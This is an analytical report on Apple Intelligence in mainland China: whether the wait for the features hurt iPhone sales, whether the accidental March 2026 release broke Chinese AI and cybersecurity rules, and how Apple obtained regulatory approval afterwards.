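The timing of Apple's decline weakens the claim that the wait hurt its sales. By Kramer's figures, Apple's share of Chinese smartphone sales fell from 19% in 2023 to 15% in 2024, but Apple Intelligence was not available in any country for most of 2024. The research firm IDC found that iPhone sales in China slipped by 0.3% in the third quarter of 2024 while Huawei's rose by 42%, according to Profit's *Apple facing hurdles in adapting Baidu AI models for China* (2024). That quarter ended four weeks before Apple released its first AI features anywhere. Chinese buyers may have preferred the AI on Huawei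 phones, but iPhone owners in other countries did not have Apple Intelligence yet either.

### Sales rose while the features were still missing

Apple reports revenue for Greater China (the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan). The region's results turned around in the last quarter of 2025.

| Quarter ended | Greater China revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2025 | $14.5 billion | −3.6% |
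| 27 December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| 28 March 2026 | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| 27 June 2026 | $18.8 billion | +22% |
| 26 September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% |

The first row comes from Capital Brief, the second from Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*, the fourth from Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) and the last from Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). The figure for the quarter ended 28 March 2026 is Apple's nine-month total minus the figures for the quarters before and after it. That quarter ended three days before the accidental release.

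Over the four quarters ended 26 September 2026, Apple took in about $82.4 billion in the region, 28% more than in the previous four. Customers in mainland China could not officially use Apple Intelligence at any time during that period.

The fall in sales in the September 2025 quarter also had a simpler explanation than the lack of Apple Intelligence. Cook told Reuters that the "primary reason" was the delay to the iPhone Air, which did not reach Chinese shops until late October. He had an interest in blaming a temporary problem, but he said the next quarter was the iPhone's best ever in Greater China.

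Shipment figures, which count the phones manufacturers send to shops and customers, show a similar trend. IDC ranked Apple second in China in the first quarter of 2026, with 19% of the market. It had been fourth a year earlier, according to Gordon. MacRumors reports that iPhone shipments rose 24.4% in the second quarter from a year earlier, making Apple the fastest-growing brand in a shrinking market, but its article does not say which firm tracked the shipments.

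Huawei's lead in 2025 is consistent with these numbers, because it covers the whole year and most of Apple's recovery came after the iPhone 17 arrived. The lead is also poor evidence for any single cause, since a few weeks' delay to one phone could produce a lead that narrow.

Apple's Greater China revenue rose 21% in the latest quarter, but it missed the $18.75 billion analysts had expected and fell 6.8% from the previous quarter, as TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026) reported. The shortfall may not be due to the lack of Apple Intelligence. Apple had changed its release schedule, and the quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026). Apple's iPad and wearables businesses also missed forecasts that quarter. Apple (2026) reported that the number of its devices in active use had reached a record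 in every region, which does not suggest that Chinese owners were leaving in large numbers.

### Why these figures cannot isolate the effect of AI

Apple Intelligence was unavailable in mainland China throughout both years being compared, so its absence cannot by itself explain why sales fell in one quarter and rose in the next. Other factors changed, several of them substantially.

Nabila Popal, an analyst at IDC, credited the recovery to the iPhone 17. She told Gordon that even its orange colour had helped, because it let buyers show that they had the newest model. She also cited a worldwide shortage of memory chips, during which Apple could outspend many Chinese competitors. In its filing, Apple attributes the growth in Greater China mainly to iPhone sales and adds that a stronger renminbi increased the revenue when converted into dollars. We can't tell from these factors how many people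 would have bought an iPhone if it had come with AI features.

A small loss could easily go unnoticed in Apple's sales figures. Suppose the missing features cost Apple 5% of its Greater China revenue in the quarter ended 27 December 2025. With the features, revenue would have been about $26.9 billion instead of $25.5 billion, and would have grown by 45% instead of 38%. Apple would have lost well over $1 billion in a quarter when its reported revenue still grew strongly.

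Comparing regions doesn't show whether the wait hurt Apple's sales. In the nine months ended 27 June 2026, sales grew by 30% in Greater China and by no more than 19% in any other region, which would be surprising if AI features were essential. But sales in Greater China were also recovering from a three-year decline, so they had more room to grow than sales in regions where Apple had been doing well.

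Apple's Greater China revenue also combines mainland sales with sales in Hong Kong, where Apple already offered parts of Apple Intelligence. It includes Macs, iPads and services as well as iPhones. Separate iPhone sales figures for Hong Kong and the mainland would allow a better comparison, though buyers in the two places differ in other ways.

Every iPhone 17 has the hardware for Apple Intelligence, and Cook had said publicly that Apple was working on a Chinese launch. Chinese buyers could reasonably assume that the features would arrive during the life of the phone, so even those who cared about AI might have bought one. In that case the wait would have reduced sales little at first, but more if customers had begun to doubt that the features were coming.

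The revenue figures show that Apple could sell iPhones in China without its AI features, but they are consistent with either a modest loss of sales or none. Better evidence than another quarter of revenue would be a survey asking people who chose a Huawei or Oppo phone whether they would have bought an iPhone if it had had these features, although people are not always good at explaining their own purchases.

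## Did the brief release break Chinese law, and was Apple punished?

The March release probably breached the Interim Measures, because Apple let ordinary iPhone owners use generative AI before completing the steps the rules require. No penalty, summons or comment from the CAC is publicly known. Chinese law gave regulators good grounds for leniency, since Apple withdrew the features within hours and no report describes any harm.

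The argument that Apple may have broken Chinese law comes mainly from You Yunting, an intellectual property lawyer at Debund Law Offices in Shanghai, who commented on the release in the *South China Morning Post*. Abdullahi quotes him as saying that Apple had pushed the feature to Chinese users before "completing security evaluation and algorithm filing". He said this could count as providing a service without meeting its legal obligations and expose Apple to administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without going to court. He thought the release might also have broken data protection rules. The Next Web reports that he warned even a brief, unintended release might count as a violation.

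You Yunting said only that Apple could have broken the rules, and neither article gives his reasoning in detail. Whether Apple did break them depends on what counts as providing a service, who provided it, and whether it matters that the release was short and accidental.

### Did Apple provide a service to the public?

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in the mainland, in the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Writing Tools and Genmoji generate text and images, and the people who received them were members of the public. Apple did not restrict the features to its own staff or invited testers, and it acknowledged that Chinese devices had been able to download and enable them. The beta label some users saw makes no difference, because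 the Measures have no exception for publicly available test versions.

It is harder to say whether Apple "provided" a service. The Measures do not define the word, and Apple could argue that a company provides a service only when it chooses to offer it, and that this release was a mistake. But users did not have to bypass any restriction. Apple's software showed them a switch, and Apple then let their phones download the models. Article 22 defines a provider by what an organisation does with generative AI and doesn't mention its intentions, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that Apple had provided a service.

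Apple could also have argued that its features fell outside Article 17, which covers only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. But Apple released tools that write text, not only photo clean-up, and it undermined the argument the same day by telling Ma that it would introduce the features once it had the necessary clearances. The Next Web overlooks Article 17's limit when it writes that all generative AI models need an assessment and a filing.

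### Which Apple company would have been responsible?

No report identifies which Apple company provided the features. It could have been the American parent or one of its Chinese subsidiaries. Which company it was affects the sanctions regulators could use, but probably not whether the Interim Measures applied.

The Measures do not limit providers to Chinese companies. In January 2026, two Han Kun lawyers reviewed a draft rule with similar wording, on AI systems that simulate human personalities. The draft covers services offered to the public in mainland China, which they read as including foreign providers and services that reach the mainland from abroad.

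If a foreign Apple company provided the features, the CAC could have called for technical measures under Article 20. These could have cut phones off from Private Cloud Compute, but they would not have stopped already downloaded models from running. Apple's withdrawal was more effective because, according to City News Service, even users who had downloaded the models lost access.

The Cybersecurity Law, which Article 21 of the Measures names as a source of penalties, applies less easily to foreign companies. It generally regulates activity on networks physically in the mainland, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). An exception for conduct abroad used to cover only attacks on critical infrastructure and similar activities. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that since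 1 January the exception has covered any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the authorities can freeze the foreign party's assets.

Even this wider exception fits the March release badly. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), cybersecurity means keeping networks stable and protecting the data on them. An unapproved writing tool does not obviously threaten either.

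A regulator would probably have started with Apple's managers in China. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law lets provincial and higher authorities call in the person in charge of a network operator if they find a significant security risk or a security incident.

### Does it matter that the release was short and accidental?

The Interim Measures set no minimum duration and do not require intent. A company could therefore breach them by accident and within an hour.

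Apple arguably never missed the deadline for the algorithm filing, which is ten working days after launch, because it ended the service on the first day. Article 17 sets no deadline for the fuller service filing.

The security assessment is a bigger problem for Apple. Article 17 includes no grace period for it, and an assessment after the release would not protect the first users. Apple may well have assessed a version for China by then, since it was already in the regulatory process. But users probably received the foreign version, and tests of Alibaba's Qwen would not have shown how Apple's own models answer questions about Chinese politics.

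The release therefore likely broke Chinese law, mainly because of the missing assessment. This is not certain, because the Measures do not define "provide" and no Chinese authority has publicly applied them to this release.

### Did users' data leave China?

Some text probably left China if users had the foreign version, but nobody has published a record of the phones' connections. If a user in Shanghai asked for a summary of a long email, for example, the phone would normally have sent the text to Private Cloud Compute. Apple had no approved service in the mainland, so the server that processed the text was probably abroad.

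The email might have included a colleague's name and phone number, which the Cybersecurity Law counts as personal information. Encryption doesn't make the email anonymous, because Apple's server still has to read it. Apple's promise to delete requests after answering them fits Article 11 of the Interim Measures, which forbids providers from illegally keeping input that could identify a user.

The data localisation rule in the Cybersecurity Law probably does not apply. Article 39 requires only operators of critical information infrastructure, such as important energy, transport or financial networks, to store personal information in mainland China. Public information services can also count as critical information infrastructure, but no report suggests that the authorities have classified Apple Intelligence this way.

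Other companies must follow the Personal Information Protection Law, which has its own conditions for sending data abroad. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the mandatory security assessment as still a key safeguard for such transfers. Whether a company needs one depends on the amount and type of data, and Apple has not disclosed how many people requested a summary that night. Under Article 2 of the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, China's data rules can also cover a foreign Apple company that processes personal information about people in the mainland while operating abroad.

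Apple could have had a problem with consent even if no data left the country. Article 43 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to explain what personal information they collect and why, and to obtain the person's consent. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices show no notice when they send a request to the company's servers. Apple may have covered this in terms users had already accepted, but none of the reports from March discusses those terms.

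Chinese regulators do enforce these rules. *促进人工智能健康发展* (Jin Xin, 2026) describes a Beijing company's app that uploaded records of which other apps people installed or removed, even when the app was not in use. It also used storage permissions it did not need when people uploaded AI avatars. The regulator ordered the company to correct this, warned it and fined it. Nothing suggests that Apple collected data in this way during the March release.

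### What penalties could Apple have faced?

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, among others. If these laws set no penalty for a breach, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

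The Cybersecurity Law has no specific fine for offering generative AI without a filing. To fine Apple under this law, a regulator would have had to find another failure, such as poor network security or not stopping prohibited content.

| Provision | What it punishes or restricts | Main sanctions | Fit with the March release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 20 | Services from outside the mainland that break the rules | Technical or other measures against the service | Possible, but only while the features were available |
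| Interim Measures, Article 21 | Breaches for which other laws set no penalty | Warning, public criticism or order to correct; suspension in serious cases | Best fit |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | Neglect of network security or emergency planning | Fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan, rising to 10 million for the worst consequences | Poor, since no attack or leak is known |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 62 | Failure to fix security defects immediately, or to inform users and the authorities | Warning, then 50,000–500,000 yuan for refusal or harm, with higher fines for severe consequences | Poor, since Apple fixed the fault quickly |
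| Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | Failure to stop prohibited content | Fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan, rising to 10 million | Poor, since no prohibited output is known |

Article 62 might still apply to Apple, because it covers failing to tell users and the authorities about a security defect as well as failing to fix one. Apple has not said whether it reported the fault to a regulator. But a failed regional block may not count as a security defect or one of the similar risks the article covers.

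The Cybersecurity Law became much stricter three months before the release. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties had been 100,000 yuan. The amended law allows up to 10 million yuan for "exceptionally severe" consequences, although the Library of Congress gives the new maximum as 2 million yuan, or about $286,000. The law does not expressly reserve the highest fines for operators of critical infrastructure, but Latham & Watkins expects regulators to use them only against those operators, because the law's example of exceptionally severe consequences is critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

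A fine of 2 million yuan would have meant little to Apple, which took in about that much every two minutes in Greater China in the last full quarter before the release. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but only in serious cases. Regulators would be unlikely to impose fines that large over a few hours of encrypted requests.

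The greater risk for Apple was probably to its pending application. The CAC could have asked for more tests or taken longer over its review without imposing a formal penalty, though no source reports that it did either.

### How strong was Apple's defence?

Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law gave Apple three possible defences. According to the National People's Congress' English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), regulators must not punish a minor violation if the company corrected it promptly and it did no harm. They may waive the penalty for a first violation if it did slight harm and the company corrected it promptly. They also must not punish a company that proves it was not at fault, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law expressly applies these defences to penalties under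 that law.

Apple's best argument was that the violation was minor. It withdrew the features within hours, and users reported no injuries, financial losses or leaked data. Article 33 does not define "minor", but market regulators in Ningxia, a region in north-western China, have published the factors they use in their own cases. They consider whether the company was only slightly at fault, was a first offender, stopped promptly and earned little or nothing from the violation. They also consider how long the violation lasted and whether the product met the relevant standards.

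Most of these factors favour Apple. The release was short, and Apple did not charge for the features. But the models users received had probably not passed China's safety tests, and the fault may have reached phones across the country. The CAC also doesn't have to follow the Ningxia list, which comes from a different regulator and applies only in that region.

A regulator might also disagree that the release did no harm. If a model without Chinese content controls produced something the law forbids, the CAC could count that as harm even if the user was happy with the answer. No such output has appeared in the reports, but only Apple and the users could know what the models produced. If the CAC did find harm, the rule for first violations would be more useful to Apple because it allows for slight harm, but it leaves the decision to the regulator.

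The no-fault defence looks weaker. A software bug can result from carelessness, so calling the incident a glitch does not prove that nobody was at fault. Apple would have needed evidence that it had taken proper precautions and could not reasonably have prevented the failure. That would be hard to show if, for example, an employee had published the wrong configuration without adequate checks. Apple has not disclosed the cause, so outsiders cannot judge how well this defence would have worked.

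If the CAC had decided to impose a penalty anyway, Article 32 would have required a lighter one if Apple had acted on its own initiative to reduce the harm. The article also reduces penalties for companies that confess to a violation before the authorities know about it. Apple may have been too late to qualify, because users were posting screenshots online before the company made any public statement.

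A successful defence against a penalty would not necessarily mean that the release was lawful. Article 57 distinguishes cases in which a regulator waives the penalty for a minor violation from cases in which it cannot establish a violation.

The time limit on penalties is unlikely to protect Apple. Article 36 bars penalties for violations that the authorities do not discover within two years, in this case by the end of March 2028. The limit is five years for violations that harm people's lives, health or financial security, but no such harm is known here. Chinese newspapers covered the March release the same day, with statements from Apple, so the CAC very likely knew about it. To rely on the limit, Apple would have to argue that press coverage does not count as discovery and that no authority had looked into the matter in time.

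### How have regulators treated other unapproved services?

The case that best supports You Yunting's warning comes from Chongqing. In 2024 Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, a small company there that ran more than ten websites, offered access to ChatGPT. The local branch of the CAC summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable the access immediately, according to Feng in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. Feng mentions no fine. The regulator said it acted because the studio had offered the service "without going through a safety assessment", which is also the most likely breach in Apple's case.

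The studio had offered ChatGPT deliberately and was still running the service when the regulator intervened. Apple had already withdrawn its features, so an order to disable them would have served little purpose.

Shanghai's treatment of first-time violators is more encouraging for Apple. In November 2025 the city's internet regulator reported on a campaign against the misuse of AI, summarised in *China TMT* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The regulator had local app stores remove 54 apps and reinspected 26 websites that it had previously ordered to take down generative AI functions. It also opened cases against three websites that refused to correct their violations, and issued its first penalties under the Interim Measures against them. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) also reports the three penalties, but neither account gives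 the amounts.

The same regulator imposed no penalties on five websites where it had found problems for the first time, including missing security assessments and tools for ghostwriting academic papers. It had the websites remove the functions and advised them on how to file. Apple's position was similar, except that it acted before any publicly known order and had already started the approval process. Apple is also a far larger company, and its mistake could have affected many more people.

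Regulators have been tougher when a service produced prohibited content. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes an AI platform in Chongqing's Rongchang district that lacked the required security and moderation systems. Its chat function had generated prohibited material, and the authorities imposed administrative penalties. The March release is not known to have produced similar material, although the foreign version would also have lacked China-specific filters.

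Chinese regulators do not always treat large companies leniently. On 28 April 2026, four weeks after Apple's mistake, the CAC publicly named three ByteDance services for failing to label AI-generated content properly. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that the authorities summoned, warned and penalised those responsible and ordered them to correct the problem. The violations included breaches of the Interim Measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Unlike Apple, however, ByteDance had released its products deliberately.

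None of these cases involved a company that released something by accident and withdrew it before a regulator is known to have intervened. They are also a poor guide to how often regulators leave such companies unpunished, because the authorities publish cases partly to deter others and have less reason to announce that they did nothing. Still, the Shanghai cases show that a regulator could respond to a missing security assessment with guidance instead of punishment.

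### What is known about the outcome?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Chinese authorities investigating or penalising Apple over the March release. Article 48 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires them to publish penalty decisions that have "certain social influence". A penalty against Apple would very probably qualify, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that they did not penalise the company.

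The lack of a public announcement is much weaker evidence that the CAC did not contact Apple privately. The CAC would not have had to announce a phone call, an informal warning or a request for an explanation. Apple was already dealing with the regulator over its application, so they may well have discussed the incident.

The release did not prevent Apple from obtaining clearance, as the CAC registered its on-device service in July, MacRumors reported. The registration was not a ruling on the March release, so it did not settle whether that release was lawful. It also does not show whether the release delayed clearance, since neither Apple nor the CAC has said when clearance would otherwise have come.

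## How did Apple get approval after March?

Apple needed approval from two authorities to launch its AI features on the iPhone. It completed its filing with the CAC on 8 July 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then added the AI models to the licences that let iPhones connect to Chinese networks. Apple opened the features to developers on 4 November but, as of 8 December, had not released them to the public.

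| Date in Beijing, 2026 | Step | What it permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Apple completes its CAC filing | Offering the AI service to the public on iPhones, as far as the CAC's rules are concerned |
| 29 September | The ministry renews the licence of the iPhone Duo | Selling that phone with the listed AI models |
| 4 November | Apple releases a developer beta of iOS 27.3 | Use by developers with a suitable iPhone |
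| 9 November | News outlets report a registration for iPad and Mac | A later launch on those devices, perhaps after further steps |
| 8 December | Apple issues a near-final version of iOS 27.3 | Final testing |
| Expected from 14 December | Apple releases iOS 27.3 | Use by all owners of a suitable iPhone |

### The July filing

The CAC published the filing on 15 July. It is in the name of Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) and covers only iPhones, as Wallstreetcn reported. A company in mainland China is therefore responsible for the approved service, and the regulator can deal with that company directly. The filing does not show which Apple company provided the features in March.

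Some of the first reports treated the filing as permission to launch. The *South China Morning Post* called it a "long-awaited licence", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026), a post on a blog about Apple. But 新浪网's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, noted that a completed filing did not mean the features were available to users, and that Apple had not yet announced a date, a list of features or the supported devices.

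An Alibaba representative said that day that Qwen would become part of Apple Intelligence on iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple's Vision headset, Daring Fireball reports. The statement went beyond the filing and described the companies' plans, since Apple had clearance only for the iPhone.

### How had Chinese rivals been selling AI phones?

Apple's service was one of seven on the July list. All seven completed their filings that month, according to 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026).

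| Phone brand | Service on the list |
|---|---|
| Apple | Apple Intelligence |
| Samsung | Galaxy AI |
| Huawei | Xiaoyi AI model |
| Xiaomi | Pengpai AI |
| OPPO | AndesGPT |
| vivo | Lanxin on-device model |
| Nubia | Nubia Doubao phone model |

Nubia is a brand of ZTE, so some reports name ZTE instead. Its service is named after Doubao, the AI assistant from ByteDance.

These were the first models the CAC had cleared specifically for smartphones, but Chinese companies were already selling phones with AI features. The July notice does not mention any earlier filings those companies relied on. The CAC's other records suggest two ways they could have operated lawfully.

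A phone maker could use a chatbot company's model. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot had completed filings by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). If a phone only passed requests to DeepSeek, as some Huawei and OPPO phones may have done, its maker needed only the simpler local registration. By 30 June 2025, 233 apps and functions had registered this way, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Phone assistants were probably among them, although neither article names any.

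A phone maker could also file its own model for use on its servers. vivo may already have done so. The name of its entry on the July list includes the Chinese word for "on-device", which the company would have had little reason to add unless it also had a version that ran elsewhere.

Neither possibility fully explains the models that ran on the phones themselves. Photo clean-up may not have needed a filing, but a model that writes text is harder to exempt. If Chinese companies were already selling phones with such models, either a general filing covered the models or the regulator tolerated them until it had a suitable test.

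In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China for the first time labelled the services as on-device and tied each one to a phone brand. An older entry could therefore plausibly have been a general filing that covered both the server and the phone version of a model. Comparing the model names on phones sold before July with the earlier lists would help to settle this.

The July list is good evidence that the CAC treated Apple and its rivals alike in July, but it does not show that they had faced the same conditions while they waited. A Chinese company could sell a phone with a DeepSeek assistant while its on-device model was under review. Apple could perhaps have registered a simple link to Qwen in the same way, but its own models needed the full filing.

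### The Mac guide in August

On 8 August, just over three weeks after the CAC's notice, Apple's Chinese support site carried a guide to connecting Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools on a Mac. Reuters found it first, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI*. Users had to sign in to their own Qwen account, and Alibaba was not allowed to train its models on what they submitted. Siri could pass photos and documents to Qwen for analysis, and Writing Tools could use it to generate text and images.

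The guide had disappeared by 9 August. Apple's support staff told Chinese media that they had received no notice of a new feature. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst, suggested to *Global Times* that Apple might still be making technical changes for the regulators.

MacRumors compared the episode to the March release, but this time Apple had withdrawn a support page with instructions rather than working software. The page could not enable the feature, and MacRumors mentioned nobody who had got Qwen working on a Mac. An employee may simply have published the page too early.

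It is still odd that Apple had a guide for the Mac but published none for the iPhone, the only device its July filing covered. One possible reason is that the guide dealt only with the link to Qwen. Alibaba had already filed Qwen, so the link may have needed only a local registration.

The guide also suggests that Apple had considered an earlier launch, perhaps in the summer. It required macOS 26.6 or later, which belongs to the generation before the autumn 2026 software. But Apple may have set that minimum because it expected some Mac owners to keep the older system.

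Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 15 September, more than two months after the filing. iPhone owners in mainland China still had no Apple Intelligence, and the Chinese release notes did not mention it, according to *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 中华网.

### The network access licences

A network access licence shows that a phone model may connect to China's public telecommunications networks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issues these licences for individual models, and a manufacturer normally needs one before selling a phone in mainland China. A company that only offers a chatbot app does not need one, because it is not selling the phone.

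On 14 October the ministry published updated records for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first foldable phone. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the ministry had renewed the licence on 29 September and added the filing numbers of three AI models.

| Model | Company | Filing number |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Apple | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 |
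| Tongyi Wanxiang, an image generator | Alibaba | Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 |

China Daily misleadingly describes all three as "newly filed". Apple's number was already on the July list, at least judging by the opening part reproduced in 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026), and Qwen's appears to date from 2023. The new development was that the ministry had linked these filings to a particular phone.

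The ministry also granted permits for the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). People who had bought their phones before the autumn would therefore not need new ones to use the approved version.

None of the three numbers belongs to Baidu, although a Baidu representative had said in July that the company was developing features with Apple. This is consistent with Baidu having a supporting role. An online image search service may not need an entry in the licence, because it is not a model installed on the phone.

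The licences help explain why the July filing did not lead immediately to a launch. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* describes the filing as initial clearance and reports that Apple needed further clearance before it could offer the features to consumers. The dates are consistent with this, as Apple released iOS 27 two weeks before the ministry renewed the iPhone Duo's licence.

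But the licences probably account for only part of the wait. The ministry renewed the iPhone Duo's licence 12 weeks after the filing, and Apple gave developers a test version five weeks later. It may have spent those five weeks finishing the software or waiting for other models' licences. The article also reports that the Chinese government must approve continuing updates to the AI models, so Apple will still have to deal with regulators after the launch.

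### From Cook's announcement to the launch

Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said in an interview in Shanghai on 15 October that Apple Intelligence had been approved for the Chinese market. The ministry had published its records the day before. Cook promised a test version by the end of the month, with translation, writing tools and photo clean-up among the first features, China Daily reported. He did not expect the AI-powered Siri to be in the first release.

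Bloomberg had reported a day earlier that Apple was aiming for December. Apple confirmed this on 30 October US time (Saturday 31 October in Beijing). Constantin (2026), in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, reported that developers would get the features on 4 November and everyone else in December, with iOS 27.3. The test version therefore came a few days later than Cook had said.

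Developers in mainland China could turn the features on after installing the beta, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). MacRumors reported the release at 3:24 am, Beijing time. This was only a test version, but its timing further weakens Gurman's argument that the hour of the March release was a sign of a mistake.

Apple released the third beta on 1 December, two weeks after the second, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). Early on 8 December, Beijing time, it followed with a release candidate, the version that Apple releases to everyone if testers find no serious problem.

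*苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (凤凰网, 2026) expected the public release the following week, beginning 14 December, and *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here* (Blake, 2026) said it could come then. Both based this on Apple's usual schedule, since Apple had promised only a December release.

### The iPad and the Mac

The iPad and Mac are on a slower schedule. When Apple announced the December launch, it said its other platforms would follow once it had the necessary approvals, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). News outlets reported a registration for the iPad and Mac on 9 November, ten days after that announcement.

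On 2 December, MacDailyNews still wrote that these devices were waiting for regulatory approval. The site may have repeated Apple's October wording without accounting for the new registration. It could also be right if Apple needs more than the registration, as it did for the iPhone after July. An iPad with a mobile connection, for example, might need an updated network access licence, while a Mac without a mobile connection might not.

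AppleInsider's *RC builds of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3 land as full release nears* (2026) reports that Apple issued release candidates for the iPhone and Mac together. Apple usually updates its systems together, and Mac owners everywhere receive the same software, so the Mac release candidate is not evidence of a Chinese launch on the Mac. Apple has not announced a Chinese launch date for the iPad or Mac.

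### Did the March release affect the timing?

No public evidence links the March release to the date of the approval, and the process seems to have begun long before the release. Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026, but the filing number contains the digits 20250616, which look like the date 16 June 2025. That may be when the Shanghai office accepted the application, more than nine months before the March release.

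The last four digits also suggest that the number was assigned when Apple applied. Apple's number ends in 0057, and the number of Alibaba's image generator, which seems to date from October 2024, ends in 0024. If Shanghai numbers its applications in order, Apple's was the 57th. According to Wallstreetcn, 171 services had completed filings there by 15 July 2026, so a number assigned on completion would probably have been much higher.

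This reading is uncertain because *China Daily* does not explain the numbers and the count may restart at some point. It also has to be consistent with the *Financial Times* report that Apple's and Alibaba's applications had already stalled in early June 2025. The office may have formally accepted the application only after that report, or Apple may have submitted a new version.

The other six services on the July list are stronger evidence against a large effect. Their makers had nothing to do with Apple's mistake, yet they completed their filings in the same month. The CAC seems to have cleared the first group of phone services together, probably once it had worked out how to assess them. The March release could have delayed Apple only if the CAC would otherwise have cleared Apple before the others, or if it delayed the whole group because of one company's error.

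In theory, the release could also have sped up approval by showing that Apple had working software and that people in China wanted it. But the CAC already knew about the product from Apple's application, and Apple's mistake gave the regulator little reason to hurry Samsung's or Huawei's filing.

A smaller effect would be hard to detect. The CAC might have asked Apple to explain the fault or retest its regional block without delaying the July date. Apple might also have become more careful and allowed more time for testing in the autumn. The CAC's correspondence with Apple could reveal such an effect, as could the date the Shanghai office sent the application to the CAC, but neither is public.

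## How does the approved version differ from the one that appeared in March?

The approved version has most of the functions that users found in March, but it uses an Apple model adapted for mainland China, Alibaba's Qwen instead of ChatGPT, and Baidu instead of Google. It also very probably checks content on the phone. It doesn't include Image Playground, which users reported in March.

The March column below assumes that users received the foreign version, which is likely but not certain. "Not reported" means that no news account from March mentions the item, so users may not have found it.

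| | March release | iOS 27.3 in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, rewriting, summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Live Translation and photo clean-up | Yes | Yes |
| Genmoji | Yes | Yes, but reportedly not the newer version |
| Image Playground | Yes | No |
| Writing new text from scratch | Not reported | Yes, with Qwen |
| Siri AI | No, Apple had not announced it | No |
| Outside chatbot | Not reported; ChatGPT in the foreign version | Qwen |
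| Visual search | Google, according to Gurman | Baidu by default |
| On-device model | Probably Apple's model for other regions | Apple's model adapted for the mainland |
| Private Cloud Compute | Probably in use | Reportedly not in use |
| Content filter made for China | Not reported | Probably; supplier unknown |
| Devices | iPhones and probably iPads | iPhones only |

### Why are some features missing?

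Bloomberg reported in mid-October that the Chinese version would lack Image Playground and the newer Genmoji and would have limited text generation, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*. Apple's announcement two weeks later included a tool for composing text with Qwen, so "limited" may mean only that Apple's own models don't write from scratch. In that case, iPhones in China would differ little in this respect from those abroad, which have relied on ChatGPT to compose text.

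People in China will still be able to create images with Qwen inside Writing Tools, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026). Alibaba's image generator Tongyi Wanxiang probably produces them, since it appears beside Qwen on the iPhone's network access licence.

Apple may have left out Image Playground because the app now depends on Apple's servers, which the Chinese version reportedly doesn't use. In March the app still ran on the phone, but Apple's support page now lists it among the features that use server-side models. Still, Apple kept an older version of Genmoji for China, so it could presumably have done the same with Image Playground.

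The approved version may also lack a feature of the Shortcuts app that, abroad, lets people ask Apple's models any question. 凤凰网 does not list it among the features Apple announced for China, although its list may be incomplete. If Apple has left it out, this may matter more for censorship than the more widely noticed omissions, because open-ended questions can then go only to Qwen, and Apple's own model will mostly work on text the user already has.

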